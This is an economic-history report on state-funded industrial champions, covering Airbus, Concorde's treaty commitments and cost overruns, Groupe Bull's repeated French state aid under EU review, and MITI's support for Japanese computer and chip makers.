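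Attention to customers does not fully explain Airbus's results. Airbus had decades of experience when it developed the A380, and airlines were at first enthusiastic about flying very large aircraft between a few big airports. By the time the A380 entered service, passengers preferred direct flights on smaller aircraft. Airbus also benefited from Boeing's mistakes. American Compass argues that after 1997 Boeing put payments to shareholders ahead of engineering, and it cites more than $30 billion of share buybacks during the development of the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes. This may help explain why Airbus took the lead, but not how it grew from nothing against a strong Boeing in the previous thirty years.

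Seabright looks instead to the nature of the industry. Aircraft production has high fixed costs, and the cost of each additional aircraft falls considerably as output grows. Aircraft also differ less from one another than cars or precision instruments do. Airlines mainly need to carry a certain number of people a certain distance, safely, at a reasonable speed and on as little fuel as possible. A newcomer can therefore specify its goal at the start, and then mainly needs money and persistence to reach it. Flexibility and openness to surprises matter less than in most high-technology industries. Seabright even suggests that a soft budget constraint, usually a source of waste, may have helped Airbus, because airlines and competitors could trust that it would still exist in ten years. A privately financed newcomer could not have promised that.

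Seabright's wider argument is that markets close failed projects down, while politicians keep them going until the failure becomes spectacular. He knows of no rigorous evidence that private managers choose better projects than politicians do. Keeping failures going is a serious handicap in most industries, because much of the growth in productivity comes from better producers replacing worse ones. Seabright cites a study of British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992 in which such replacement accounted for half the growth in output per worker. The American car industry had 300 makers in 1900, and all but three disappeared. Successful aircraft makers, by contrast, tend to be large and long-lived, so an inability to close firms down does less damage in their industry.

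The argument fits Airbus well, perhaps because Seabright made it after the company had succeeded. Concorde came from the same industry and some of the same governments but failed commercially, so high fixed costs and patient money are not enough for commercial success. Seabright asks whether Airbus avoided the same failure only by luck. He and Works in Progress can both be right, since patient public money gave Airbus time to find customers and Béteille used that time well, but a single success is not enough to tell how much the money and Béteille each contributed.

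Seabright's explanation does imply, however, that patient public money should do worst in industries where technology and customers' needs change quickly, because a champion will then keep spending on a plan that no longer makes sense. He wrote that if national champions had dominated the computer industry in the 1970s, everyone would still be using mainframes.

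## Programme histories of Concorde and Groupe Bull

Seabright names Concorde and Bull among the failures that future European champions might resemble. British cabinet papers and ministers' answers to Parliament record Concorde's costs from the first estimate to the last bill. The European Commission examined Bull's accounts several times between 1992 and 2004 to decide whether France could keep supporting the company. In both cases, officials knew the investment was going badly years before the state stopped paying.

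### A treaty without an exit

In March 1959 a committee of British aircraft makers and government researchers recommended building a supersonic airliner to carry about 150 passengers non-stop across the Atlantic. It expected development to cost £75–95 million and predicted demand for 150 to 500 aircraft. At a 1998 seminar of former ministers, officials and engineers, Nick Gardner, who later prepared the aviation ministry's estimates, recalled that the committee's members were essentially engineers, with no economist among them. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) contains the participants' recollections and a history based on cabinet papers.

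The British government first looked for an American partner, but American officials wanted a faster aircraft made of steel and would not commit themselves. France, whose engineers had arrived at a very similar design, was more willing. The Treasury objected from the start. In June 1961 the Chancellor, Selwyn Lloyd, proposed abandoning the aircraft, and in June 1962 Henry Brooke, then a Treasury minister, warned of the financial risks. By November Brooke had left the Treasury, but he still worried in Cabinet that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline expected to fly the aircraft, would put in any money of their own. Even the committee that studied the plan for the Cabinet thought it could not be justified on normal economic grounds, but it feared that refusing might push Britain out of large passenger aircraft altogether. Sir Peter Baldwin, who attended the Cabinet as an official,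 remembered Prime Minister Harold Macmillan ending the discussion by saying that he was not going to let de Gaulle do it alone.

The two governments signed the treaty on 29 November 1962 and agreed to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally. In July the draft had covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft. The final text covered both design and production, and it had no clause that let either side withdraw.

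Christopher Benjamin, private secretary to successive aviation ministers, searched the files and found no explanation for the missing break clause. When he had asked Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, Thorneycroft replied that nobody could start something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping. Eileen Denza, then a junior Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British had left the clause out on purpose because they expected the French to back out. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first proposed a joint aircraft to France in 1959, said he had grown tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought a joint one would be harder to cancel. The successive drafts are firm evidence of how the commitment grew, but the only evidence of the motives is what witnesses recalled more than thirty years later. None of them described the omission as an oversight.

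In October 1964 Britain's new Labour government announced, without consulting France, that it wished to re-examine Concorde. Ministers meant to cancel it. Their law officers advised that if France sued at the international court in The Hague, Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million, more than the two countries had expected to spend on development. France could also have continued alone. Denza, who had researched the likely damages, pointed out that France would then have taken all the credit while Britain paid half the cost. The Cabinet gave way in January 1965, because the treaty had turned a soft budget constraint into a legal duty to keep paying.

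Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister at the time, later heard hints that the decisive French note had been France's last attempt to save the project. He believed that a confidential approach could have arranged "a quiet funeral". Handel Davies, who worked closely with French officials, had no doubt that the French would have gone to court. The legal advice came before the retreat and ministers took it seriously, but historians cannot establish what France would have done, because Britain never made the confidential approach.

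### From the first estimate to the final bill

The Concorde cost figures below come from ministers' written answers in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The 1962 estimate is from Hansard (1985), and the later figures are from Hansard (1975, 1976, 1982, 2003).

| Date or period | What the figure covers | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Estimated British spending | 75–85 |
| March 1974 | Estimated development cost, both countries | 1,070 |
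| March 1975 | Estimated development cost, both countries | 1,096 |
| March 1976 | Estimated development cost, both countries | 1,154 |
| To the end of 1980 | Actual development cost, both countries | 1,126 |
| 1956–57 to 1986–87 | All British government spending | 1,358 gross, 1,062 after receipts |

The last two rows add up spending from different years without adjusting for inflation. In 1985 the government told the House of Lords that it had no figures at constant prices. The 1975 estimate combines past spending at the prices of the time with future spending at January 1975 prices.

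Britain's share of the final development cost was £574 million, about seven times the 1962 estimate. Inflation explains only part of the increase. By the end of 1974 Britain had spent £436 million on development, and retail prices were a little over twice as high as in 1962. Even if Britain had spent it all at late-1974 prices, the total would have been about £200 million in 1962 money, more than double the estimate. Much of the spending came earlier, when a pound bought more, so the real overrun was larger. Inflation mattered most near the end. Between March 1975 and March 1976 the estimate for both countries rose by £58 million. The minister attributed £46 million to pay and prices and £21 million to exchange rates, and smaller changes in both directions accounted for the difference.

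The early overruns came mostly from the design. To reach agreement in 1962, the partners started work on two versions, a long-range one for Britain and a medium-range one for France, and dropped the French version only later. The engine came from a British bomber, the TSR-2, and when Britain cancelled the bomber in 1965, the Concorde programme had to pay the engine's whole development cost. The aircraft also had almost no margin for error, since passengers and baggage made up only 6 per cent of its take-off weight. Gardner described how growing weight required a larger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so the engineers added a bulge. The bulge increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel and a heavier structure to carry it, and the added weight required an even bigger wheel. The engineers redesigned the aircraft completely at least twice, and each aircraft cost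 about four times as much to produce as they had expected.

Some of this was foreseeable. In 1967 Peter Champion, an aerodynamicist at the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), the main British manufacturer, compared Concorde with earlier projects and forecast its final weight, cost and delays. He predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds, and the actual figure was 405,000. His managing director first told him to tear up the paper but later accepted the analysis. This is Champion's own account, but his weight forecast is easy to check against the result.

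The governments had expected the firms to pay for production, but admitted in 1966 that the firms would not. According to Hansard (1980), British manufacturers had spent £366 million on production by the end of 1979 and received £146 million from sales and leases. French manufacturers had spent 3,386 million francs and received 1,552 million. In both countries, this income covered less than half the cost of production, not counting development costs.

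In 1973 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, gave two reasons why officials had struggled to contain Concorde's cost. The project was exceptionally speculative, and the governments had committed to all of it at once, with no points at which they could stop.

### Lost options and free aircraft

In early November 1962 a Cabinet paper warned that airlines might buy "substantially less than 170" Concordes. Less than three weeks later the new aviation minister, Julian Amery, told the Cabinet that sales would reach at least 150 to 170. When the two governments later compared forecasts, British officials expected at most 50 sales, while their French colleagues still spoke of 150 or 200. Gardner said that no economic appraisal had shown any chance of recovering the development cost.

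By May 1967 sixteen airlines had taken 74 options on Concorde. These only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, the head of BAC, called them phoney orders. Airlines had signed up largely because they feared falling behind competitors, and many also held options on a planned American supersonic airliner. The Americans gave up that project in 1971, which removed much of the pressure. Pan American and TWA dropped their Concorde options in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed.

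The planners also thought that Concorde could compete with fares about 20 per cent above the normal level, but Champion pointed out that they had based this on a comparison with the subsonic jets of the 1960s. By the time Concorde entered service, however, it faced wide-bodied jets with much lower costs per seat.

In early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials concluded that Concorde was commercially unviable. The British government published the costs of five options, from immediate cancellation to a programme of 60 aircraft. In July Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete only the 16 production aircraft already in hand. The decision took them about fifteen minutes, according to Ken Binning, who ran the British side of the programme. Fourteen of the aircraft entered service, seven with British Airways (BOAC's successor) and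 seven with Air France.

The chairman of BOAC, the state airline, questioned the purchase of Concorde in 1962, and the ministry's senior official warned that it could not easily build up the aircraft makers while obliging BOAC to act commercially. The government solved the problem by underwriting BOAC's commitment. British Airways later paid £160 million for five aircraft. In 1979 the government let it write off this cost in exchange for 80 per cent of any future surplus from flying them, but no surplus appeared. In 1984 the airline paid £16.5 million for the stock of spare parts, took over the cost of technical support from the government and no longer had to share its profits from the aircraft.

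Owen therefore describes the aircraft as in effect free. Jock Lowe, a British Airways manager and Concorde pilot, disputed this, because supporting the aircraft cost more than £10 million in the first year alone. Concorde later earned enough operating profit from very high fares to keep flying, but the airline did not have to earn back the price of the aircraft, let alone the cost of developing them. Gardner added that some airlines would have refused a Concorde even if it were free.

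### Henderson's "Two British Errors"

"Two British Errors" (1977), by the economist David Henderson, is the best-known attempt to estimate the loss to Britain. The errors were Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations. Henderson had seen the Concorde programme from inside government as chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. He presented his results in a lecture in May 1976, four months after Concorde's first commercial flights, and later described the work as a mid-term cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis combines past and expected future costs and benefits, and usually also counts what the money could have earned elsewhere.

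*When Missions Fail* (2023), an Oxford working paper, puts Henderson's combined estimate for Concorde and the reactors at about £33 billion in 2023 prices. This is not comparable with the £1,062 million in the official accounts, because it includes the reactors and is in much later prices. Henderson made his estimates mid-programme, but the official forecast of Concorde's development costs at the time of the lecture, £1,154 million, was within 3 per cent of the final figure. Decades later, Henderson wrote in *Nuclear Engineering International* that his estimates of the losses were arguably not far wrong.

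Henderson blamed the errors partly on a form of capture, in which government engineers, who favoured both programmes, had a monopoly on advice to ministers. The 1959 committee fits this account, and so does an admission by Davies, one of the most senior government engineers on Concorde, that he and his colleagues may have let enthusiasm cloud their judgement. The Cabinet papers fit it less well, because they show that ministers chose to build Concorde even though Treasury ministers had repeatedly told them it would lose money and the committee that prepared the 1962 decision had agreed.

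Outsiders had much less information. Binning recalled that a study organised largely by British Airways, published in March 1974, was the first public estimate of how few aircraft airlines were likely to want. By then the programme was more than eleven years old, and throughout that time members of Parliament and journalists could question the rising cost but had no official forecast of demand to compare it with. Secrecy may well have helped Concorde through its early reviews, but it does not explain the decision of July 1974, four months after the figures were published.

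*Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a Soft Machines essay, criticises the influence of Henderson's paper. It suggests that the paper gave rise to the Treasury's "morbid fear" of white elephants, and complains that Britain now struggles to build even essential projects. The losses Henderson reports show how much one decision without a way out can cost, but he chose two extreme cases, so they cannot show how large state projects do on average.

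### Bull's many owners

Bull's difficulties began while it was still a private company. It had made punched-card machines since the 1930s and moved into computers in the 1950s, but it ran short of money. In 1964 the American company General Electric rescued it by taking control. Two years later President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a computer industry under French control. The American government had recently blocked the export of a powerful computer wanted for France's nuclear programme, which made dependence on American suppliers look dangerous.

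The champion of the Plan Calcul was a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), formed from several smaller French manufacturers. The French state was thus supporting a competitor of Bull, which by then belonged to the American company General Electric. General Electric sold its computer business to Honeywell, another American company, in 1970. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in the Unidata consortium, whose members quarrelled. The French government ended the consortium in 1975 by choosing to merge CII with Honeywell Bull. The merger left Honeywell with a large stake in the national champion, although the policy had been meant to free France from American computer makers.

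A Socialist government nationalised Bull in 1982. In eighteen years the company had passed from private French owners to General Electric, then to Honeywell, then to a Franco-American merger and finally to the state. Airbus used long-term public funding to follow one plan for decades. The French government funded computers just as persistently, but it kept changing partners and plans, so none of its plans had as long to work.

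### Losses and aid

Under state ownership Bull made a net profit in 1988 and then none for years. According to The Independent's *EC opens inquiry into Bull state aid*, it lost 15 billion francs in the three years to 1992. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994* (1994) reports that it lost another 1.98 billion in the first half of 1993 and, before 700 million of restructuring charges, 843 million in the first half of 1994. It also reports that sales fell from 35 billion francs in 1990 to 30 billion in 1992.

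The Commission had to approve such support because EU law restricts state aid. It recorded the following payments and plans.

| When | Support from the French state | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 4 billion francs of capital, plus 2.68 billion for research | Approved in 1992 |
| February 1993 | 2.5 billion francs as an advance | Approved in October 1994 |
| December 1993 | 5.5 billion francs of capital | Approved in October 1994 |
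| 1994 | 3.1 billion francs of capital | Approved in October 1994 |
| December 2001 and June 2002 | €450 million loan | Approved in November 2002, repayable by June 2003 |
| From 31 December 2004 | €517 million grant | Approved in December 2004 |

The support up to 1994 comes to 17.8 billion francs, or €2.7 billion at the franc's eventual conversion rate. This includes 1.6 billion francs that France Télécom, the state telephone company, contributed as part of the capital announced in December 1993 (Lambert and Harrison, 1994, *Commission halts French aid to computer firm*).

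France paid Bull an advance in February 1993, before the company had a restructuring plan, and paid most of the next instalment before the European Commission had ruled on it. In January 1994 the Commission ordered France to stop the payments. It also complained that a French reply that month answered none of its questions. Without the advance, Bull would have ended 1992 with debts greater than its assets. Even with it, the company owed more than 10 billion francs, 27 times its shareholders' equity.

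The French government argued that putting new capital into Bull would cost less than letting it go into liquidation, which would make the state liable for all of the company's debts. The Commission disagreed, saying that a shareholder in a limited company can lose only what it has invested and that France was confusing its role as an owner with its responsibility for social policy. It added that if French law did make the state liable for all the debts, a prudent owner would have acted much earlier, before they had grown so large.

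The Commission also compared Bull with its competitors, because most traditional computer makers were in trouble. IBM also lost money in 1991 and 1992, but in 1992 it generated enough cash to fund its investments without new money from shareholders. Siemens supported its loss-making computer business, but that business supplied other parts of the company, whereas Bull had no such link with a larger group. NEC of Japan put 379 million francs into Bull alongside the state, but the Commission found this too small to count as evidence of private investor confidence. NEC also had a special reason to invest, since the stake gave it access to French public buyers.

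Yet the Commission approved the aid. It accepted that Europe needed a competitive computer industry, and the harm to competitors seemed limited because Bull's market share was small and falling. In return, France had to complete the restructuring plan, report on it regularly and pay further aid only in accordance with EU law. The treaties leave ownership to the member states, so the Commission could not order a privatisation and relied on France's promise to carry one out. It also required that an industrial partner buy a significant stake in Bull, or else that Bull sell some of its businesses. The Independent reported that the approval angered Bull's competitors. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the government had promised to recapitalise Bull "one last time".

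France then kept several of its promises. It privatised Bull, brought in NEC and France Télécom as partners and sold or closed loss-making divisions. Bull's workforce fell from 44,500 in 1990 to 24,000 in 1995 and 11,500 in 1999. But the privatised company bet heavily on internet services just before the technology market crashed, and in December 2001 the state began lending to it again. Bull missed the June 2003 deadline for repaying the €450 million it had borrowed, and the Commission took France to court.

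The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 December 2004* (2005) allowed a grant of €517 million, equal to the loan plus interest. Bull had to repay the loan before it could receive the grant. It would also give the state 23.5 per cent of its pre-tax profits for eight years, which French officials valued at €50–60 million. Private lenders shared the loss, since holders of Bull's convertible bonds had to give up about 90 per cent of their claims.

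EU guidelines normally allowed restructuring aid only once in ten years, and Bull's ten years had not quite passed. The Commission could make an exception only for unforeseeable events that were not the company's fault, and it found that the scale of the technology crash qualified. In the same decision, however, it attributed Bull's difficulties above all to poor technological choices and a focus on markets where the company was unsuccessful. The crash surely made matters worse, but the exception was generous because Bull had chosen its own strategy.

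### Why neither government stopped sooner

Britain, with Concorde, and France, with Bull, each concluded that stopping would cost more than continuing. For Britain this was a reasonable reading of the law, since the treaty bound it and its own lawyers expected to lose in court. France's argument was much weaker, because it assumed that the state had to pay debts it had never guaranteed. Even without a treaty, an owner's unwillingness to let creditors and employees bear the loss can make stopping expensive.

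Employment and national pride both favoured continued state support for Concorde and Bull. Tony Benn, the minister responsible for Concorde in the late 1960s and again in 1974, represented Bristol, where much of the British work took place. The test pilot Brian Trubshaw remembered a mass meeting of aircraft workers at which someone handed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on them. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, thought that more than 90 per cent of French opinion opposed cancellation, though he cited no poll. Factory closures and foreign ownership of Bull were sensitive subjects in France, where unemployment was rising. In 2004 Bull's employee representatives urged the Commission to approve the aid.

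The form of the two projects also made a difference. A half-finished aircraft is useless, so ministers could only continue Concorde or cancel it. For a decade they considered cancelling it every three to six months, and each time they postponed the decision. Benjamin wondered whether this had delayed the aircraft until airlines had already chosen the Boeing 747, in which case Britain paid for Concorde without giving it the best chance of selling. Bull, by contrast, could shrink. The state never closed it but paid for redundancies and factory closures, and by 1999 it had about a quarter as many employees as in 1990.

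Bull's history illustrates Seabright's point that politicians are worse than markets at ending failed projects. General Electric made the same bad investment in the company as the French state later did, but withdrew after six years, while the state was still paying more than two decades after nationalisation. Seabright attributes such persistence to electoral pressure and lobbying, and thinks many champions are "too prestigious to fail".

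Concorde fits less well with Seabright's view that politicians may choose projects as well as markets do. In 1962 the manufacturers and BOAC would not risk their own money on it, and they were right. A market test would probably have stopped the project at the outset, so choosing it was as much a mistake as failing to end it. Seabright himself notes that politicians choose badly when they favour large, visible, high-technology projects, and that they often ignore what else the same engineers could have done. Still, one aircraft cannot show that private managers choose better overall.

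Politicians can also end projects when no commitment binds them. Between February and April 1965, the British government that had just spared Concorde cancelled three military aircraft, including the TSR-2. One large difference was that Concorde had a treaty and a foreign partner. The comparison is imperfect because the other cancellations may have helped to save Concorde. Jenkins thought that cancelling all four projects within half a year would have been too much for the industry. Even so, the comparison suggests that the problem lies less with politicians than with commitments that make it too expensive to stop at any point.

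### What the money left behind

Defenders of Concorde say that it taught Britain and France to build aircraft together and gave them skills and suppliers that later served Airbus. The evidence for this is better for France than for Britain. Before the project started, Benjamin visited Toulouse, the centre of French aircraft production, and compared it to a set of huts on an air base. French negotiators then argued at length for the right to make advanced parts such as the brakes, and he took this as an effort to build up French technology. Toulouse assembled the French Concordes and later became the home of Airbus.

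Concorde may have reduced Britain's involvement in Airbus. Sir Philip Jones, who ran the British Concorde programme before Binning, said that it had made British involvement in Airbus a low priority, and that ministers had considered cancelling Concorde to join Airbus. Another official, John McEnery, disagreed with his account of why Britain had chosen to build a supersonic aircraft, noting that Britain had also been active in the early Airbus talks. But Britain spent far more on Concorde. A list in Hansard (1982) puts British launch aid for the first Airbus, the A300B, at £1 million, and for all 18 civil aircraft on the list, going back to 1950, at about £105 million. Britain's share of Concorde's development cost more than five times that total, though some of the older sums were in pounds that were worth more. France pursued both projects at once, so its experience cannot show whether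 Concorde helped Airbus or whether starting Airbus earlier would have taught the same lessons more cheaply.

The case for Bull as a national champion rests on what the company makes now. Atos, a French computer services company, bought it in 2014 and later ran into serious financial trouble itself. On 31 July 2025 Atos agreed to sell its advanced computing business, by then again named Bull, to the French state. Smirnova reported in *Atos Group finalise la vente de Bull* that the sale closed in March 2026 at a value of up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later conditions. The business has more than 3,000 employees, had sales of about €720 million in 2025 and owns the only supercomputer factory in Europe, at Angers in western France. According to The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos' strategic operations*, the state is now the sole shareholder, and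 the operations include supercomputers for France's nuclear deterrent.

Decideo's *L'État finalise l'acquisition de Bull et positionne la France à la pointe* quotes ministers who presented the French state's purchase of Bull as a matter of technological sovereignty and a way to keep critical defence skills in France. They pointed to JUPITER, a very large supercomputer that Bull had delivered to a German research centre, and to the value of such machines for training AI models. Rahmoune (2026), in *Supercalculateurs*, reported that Bull won a €388 million contract in August 2026 to supply a supercomputer to Finland in 2027.

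If Bull had closed in 1993, Europe might have no supercomputer factory today. But the governments that paid for its survival were not trying to build one. In 2004 France based its case to the Commission on business servers and services, and mentioned scientific computing only as one of several chances for growth. Nobody can say whether another European company would have built such a factory instead, perhaps by hiring Bull's engineers. The factory also gives Europe only partial independence, since the Finnish machine will use accelerator chips from the American company AMD.

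The French state's reasons for owning Bull have changed more than once. In the early 1990s the government told the Assemblée nationale that the company had become too dependent on the state since its nationalisation and had to face the market. In 2026 the economy ministry welcomed the state's return as a long-term shareholder that would guarantee Bull's stability.

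## Programme histories of Japan's computer and chip makers under MITI

France kept trying to build one computer company that could stand up to IBM. Japan's industry ministry, MITI, faced the same American rival but usually supported several domestic makers at once, among them Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. In the late 1950s Japan still relied on IBM and other foreign suppliers. By the 1980s it was exporting mainframes, as Marie Anchordoguy recounts in her history of the industry, *Computers Inc.*

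### How MITI steered firms

MITI's strongest powers came from Japan's postwar shortage of dollars. Japanese firms needed official permission to pay foreign suppliers for machines, parts or patent licences, and other rules restricted foreign investment in Japan. Officials could therefore influence which firms obtained foreign technology, and on what terms, without spending public money.

The Japanese government used its control over foreign payments to bargain with IBM. The Foreign Exchange Law of 1949 prevented IBM's Japanese subsidiary from sending patent and technical fees to its parent company. In 1956 the subsidiary asked the government to approve an agreement that would let it pay royalties, but IBM was refusing to license its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers. The government withheld approval until October 1960, when MITI accepted IBM's royalty terms and IBM agreed to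 license the patents. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020), eight makers had initialled licences by November, and Sharp and others followed. They paid 5 per cent on machines and 1 per cent on components for five years' use of IBM's current and future patents. Because MITI had bargained for the whole industry, the technology did not go to a single favoured company.

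Tariffs and quotas made foreign computers more expensive, and government offices and the state telephone company, NTT, bought mainly from Japanese suppliers. The government also supported the industry with public loans. The GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency, reported in 1982 that Japan had kept interest rates artificially low for most of the post-war period, so firms wanted to borrow more than lenders could supply. A public loan was therefore worth more than the interest it saved, because a firm might otherwise have been unable to borrow.

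Officials also relied on administrative guidance, informal requests that had no legal force. Firms had good reason to comply, since the same ministry issued permits. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal refused MITI's request to cut its steel output, but gave way after the ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal. Guidance often left no public record, so outsiders could hardly tell whether the ministry was leading an industry or following it. Retiring officials also commonly took senior posts in firms they had dealt with. The conflict of interest was most serious in nuclear power, which the ministry both promoted and oversaw.

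These powers faded as Japan opened its markets. Japan freed all imports of integrated circuits in 1974 under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. MITI then had to rely more on subsidies and persuasion.

### How JECC's rentals worked

In the 1960s many customers rented computers instead of buying them. IBM could afford to wait years for the rent, but its Japanese competitors could barely pay to develop their machines. In August 1961 the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) began buying computers from seven makers and renting them to customers, so the makers no longer had to wait for the rent. JECC borrowed from a state investment fund, banks and life insurers.

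A customer who wanted to rent a computer applied to JECC, which bought it from the maker and rented it to the customer. After the first year, the customer could return it at any time with three months' notice. The maker then had to buy it back at its remaining book value, as the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* (2020) explains.

In an invented example, a maker delivers one computer a year, and each costs 80 to build. The maker can either rent each computer out for 25 a year for five years, or receive 100 from JECC on delivery and let JECC collect the rent. The table shows the maker's total cash at the end of each year, ignoring interest.

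| End of year | Maker rents out its own computers | Maker sells to JECC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −55 | 20 |
| 2 | −85 | 40 |
| 3 | −90 | 60 |
| 4 | −70 | 80 |
| 5 | −25 | 100 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 |

A maker earns 125 in rent from each computer it leases out itself, compared with 100 from selling it to JECC, but it must first borrow up to 90 per computer to collect that rent. If it doubled its deliveries every year, it would be 550 short after four years, so winning more customers from IBM would make it run out of money sooner.

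JECC did not protect a maker that built a poor computer. Suppose a computer costs 80 to make, and JECC buys it for 100 and writes off 20 each year. If the customer returns it after two years, the maker must buy it back for 60. The maker has then received a net 40 and has to find another user for the machine. Makers got their money early but still bore the loss when customers were dissatisfied, so JECC avoided much of the soft budget constraint.

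Anchordoguy thinks JECC played a key role in helping young firms compete with IBM. A paper from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says a tax rule for computers that makers would later buy back brought an extremely modest benefit. The loans, which that assessment doesn't cover, probably mattered more. *Internationalization and International Competitiveness in Computer Companies (the 1950s to the 1990s)* (Takahashi, 2018) draws on an earlier comparison of Bull and JECC that stressed the importance of financial strength in this business. Bull ran short of money in 1964, by which time JECC had been financing rentals for three years.

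### Several rivals at once

MITI wanted fewer, larger computer makers, but it did not merge them. It brought them together in research consortia, which are joint projects between competing firms. Fujitsu, NEC and Oki formed the first computer consortium in July 1962 with a subsidy, and by November 1964 they had completed a large computer called FONTAC, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

By then IBM had announced the System/360, a family of compatible computers. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Establishment of the Ultra-High-Performance Electronic Computer Research Association*, MITI feared that the System/360 would dominate the Japanese market, and in 1966 it started a larger project with NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu. The three firms also set up a joint software company. MITI hoped this company would write one operating system for all their computers, but the IPSJ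 Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Software (joint investment by NEC, Hitachi, and Fujitsu)* reports that the firms could not agree. A shared system would have helped customers by letting them switch easily between makers, but it would also have made it harder for each maker to keep its customers.

In 1972 six makers submitted development plans to MITI in three pairs: Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi with Oki. The paired firms shared some development but kept their own factories and customers, whereas France merged CII with Honeywell Bull in 1975. Japanese officials could still compare one firm's claims with another's, and a bad technical choice by one maker did not ruin the whole industry. Anchordoguy credits this competition with avoiding the slow technical progress that protection often brings.

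Japan's computer makers differed from Bull in more than their rivalry. Most were divisions of large electrical companies, which could cover years of losses with profits from telephone exchanges or household appliances. The European Commission had made the same point when it compared Bull with Siemens. Japan's home market was also larger than France's, with more room for several makers to reach a workable size. Japan's support for several firms may therefore have been partly a result of its industrial strength, not only a cause.

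### The VLSI project

In the mid-1970s, reports reached Japan that IBM would base its next computers on much denser chips. MITI responded with a consortium on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of putting many thousands of components on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part from 1976 to 1980.

MITI's successor, METI, puts the total cost of the VLSI project at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* gives about 70 billion and the same public share. The museum's timeline gives 110 billion yen, but the two lower figures agree closely. On METI's figures the firms paid 60 per cent, so they had a strong reason to stop work that looked useless.

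MITI had to find research that competitors would share. The project therefore designated its themes as non-competitive, METI reports. For example, all five firms needed better ways to draw very fine circuits on silicon, but none sold such methods to customers. Researchers from the firms and from a government laboratory worked on these problems together. Work closer to products went to two groups, one formed by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other by NEC and Toshiba.

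In the 1980s Japanese firms took the lead in memory chips, starting with the 64K generation (about 64,000 bits per chip). The Computer History Museum's *1978* attributes this lead to the VLSI programme and a commercial phase that followed. American officials and firms complained that Japan was "targeting" their industry, and the United States later set up research consortia of its own.

The timing is only weak evidence that the subsidy had a large effect. NTT had already started a chip project, and all five firms had commercial reasons to work on denser memory, so they would surely have done some of this research separately. The best argument for the subsidy is that it kept the firms from each having to solve the same basic problems and brought them to market earlier than they could have managed alone. Even a year's lead is valuable in memory chips, because prices fall quickly once competitors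 arrive.

### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's next famous computer project, the Fifth Generation, began in 1982 and was far more ambitious. It aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge as well as calculate. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For instance, if the computer is told that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, it can use a rule about grandparents to deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A computer searching through many such rules can follow several lines of deduction at once, so the researchers planned special machines with many processors.

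The Fifth Generation Computer Project had a budget of 54.15 billion yen and a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The firms lent researchers to the project. They had shared the cost of VLSI but declined to do so this time, so MITI paid.

The hardware fell short of the project's first announcements and then partly caught up. An observer quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) called the then-current machine, with 64 processors, quite a step down from the 1,000 first promised. By the time the project ended in 1992, the researchers had built five models of parallel machine. The largest that the IPSJ Computer Museum lists had 512 processors, and the museum calls the system the world's fastest and largest of its kind.

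That kind of computer had hardly any buyers. Its hardware suited logic programs, so companies would have had to rewrite years of software written for ordinary machines. Ordinary processors also became cheaper and faster every year, so a special machine soon lost much of its speed advantage. The makers knew what their customers wanted and continued to sell conventional computers.

The project had some benefits. An American scientist told the Los Angeles Times that it published all its results openly. According to a 1992 New York Times report, summarised by Watkins, it trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. Thousands seems high for a project with a staff of about 100, unless the count includes people who learned the methods at the member firms.

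The two projects differed more clearly in whether firms would pay for them than in their technical results. The firms wanted the VLSI chips anyway and paid most of the project's cost. They would not pay for the Fifth Generation, just as Concorde's manufacturers and BOAC would not put their own money into the aircraft in 1962, and their doubts proved well founded. Willingness to pay is an imperfect test, since firms may also refuse to fund basic research that is useful to everyone. MITI could reasonably have paid for such research alone, but then it should not have expected a product.

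### The car makers that would not merge

The car industry shows most clearly what MITI could not do. In May 1961 the ministry announced a policy to combine the car makers into fewer, larger groups and restrict new entrants, and it later proposed a bill to the same end. MITI thought that Japanese car makers were too small to survive the foreign competition that was coming as Japan opened its markets.

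At the time, Honda made motorcycles but was developing a small truck and a sports car. If the bill passed before Honda began selling them, it might never enter the industry. According to Honda, it hurried its designs along, showed them at the Japan motor show in October 1962, and in 1963 became the last domestic company to enter the car market. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, had long argued against protection. According to the Association for Asian Studies, he believed limits on imported cars would only keep Japanese products inferior.

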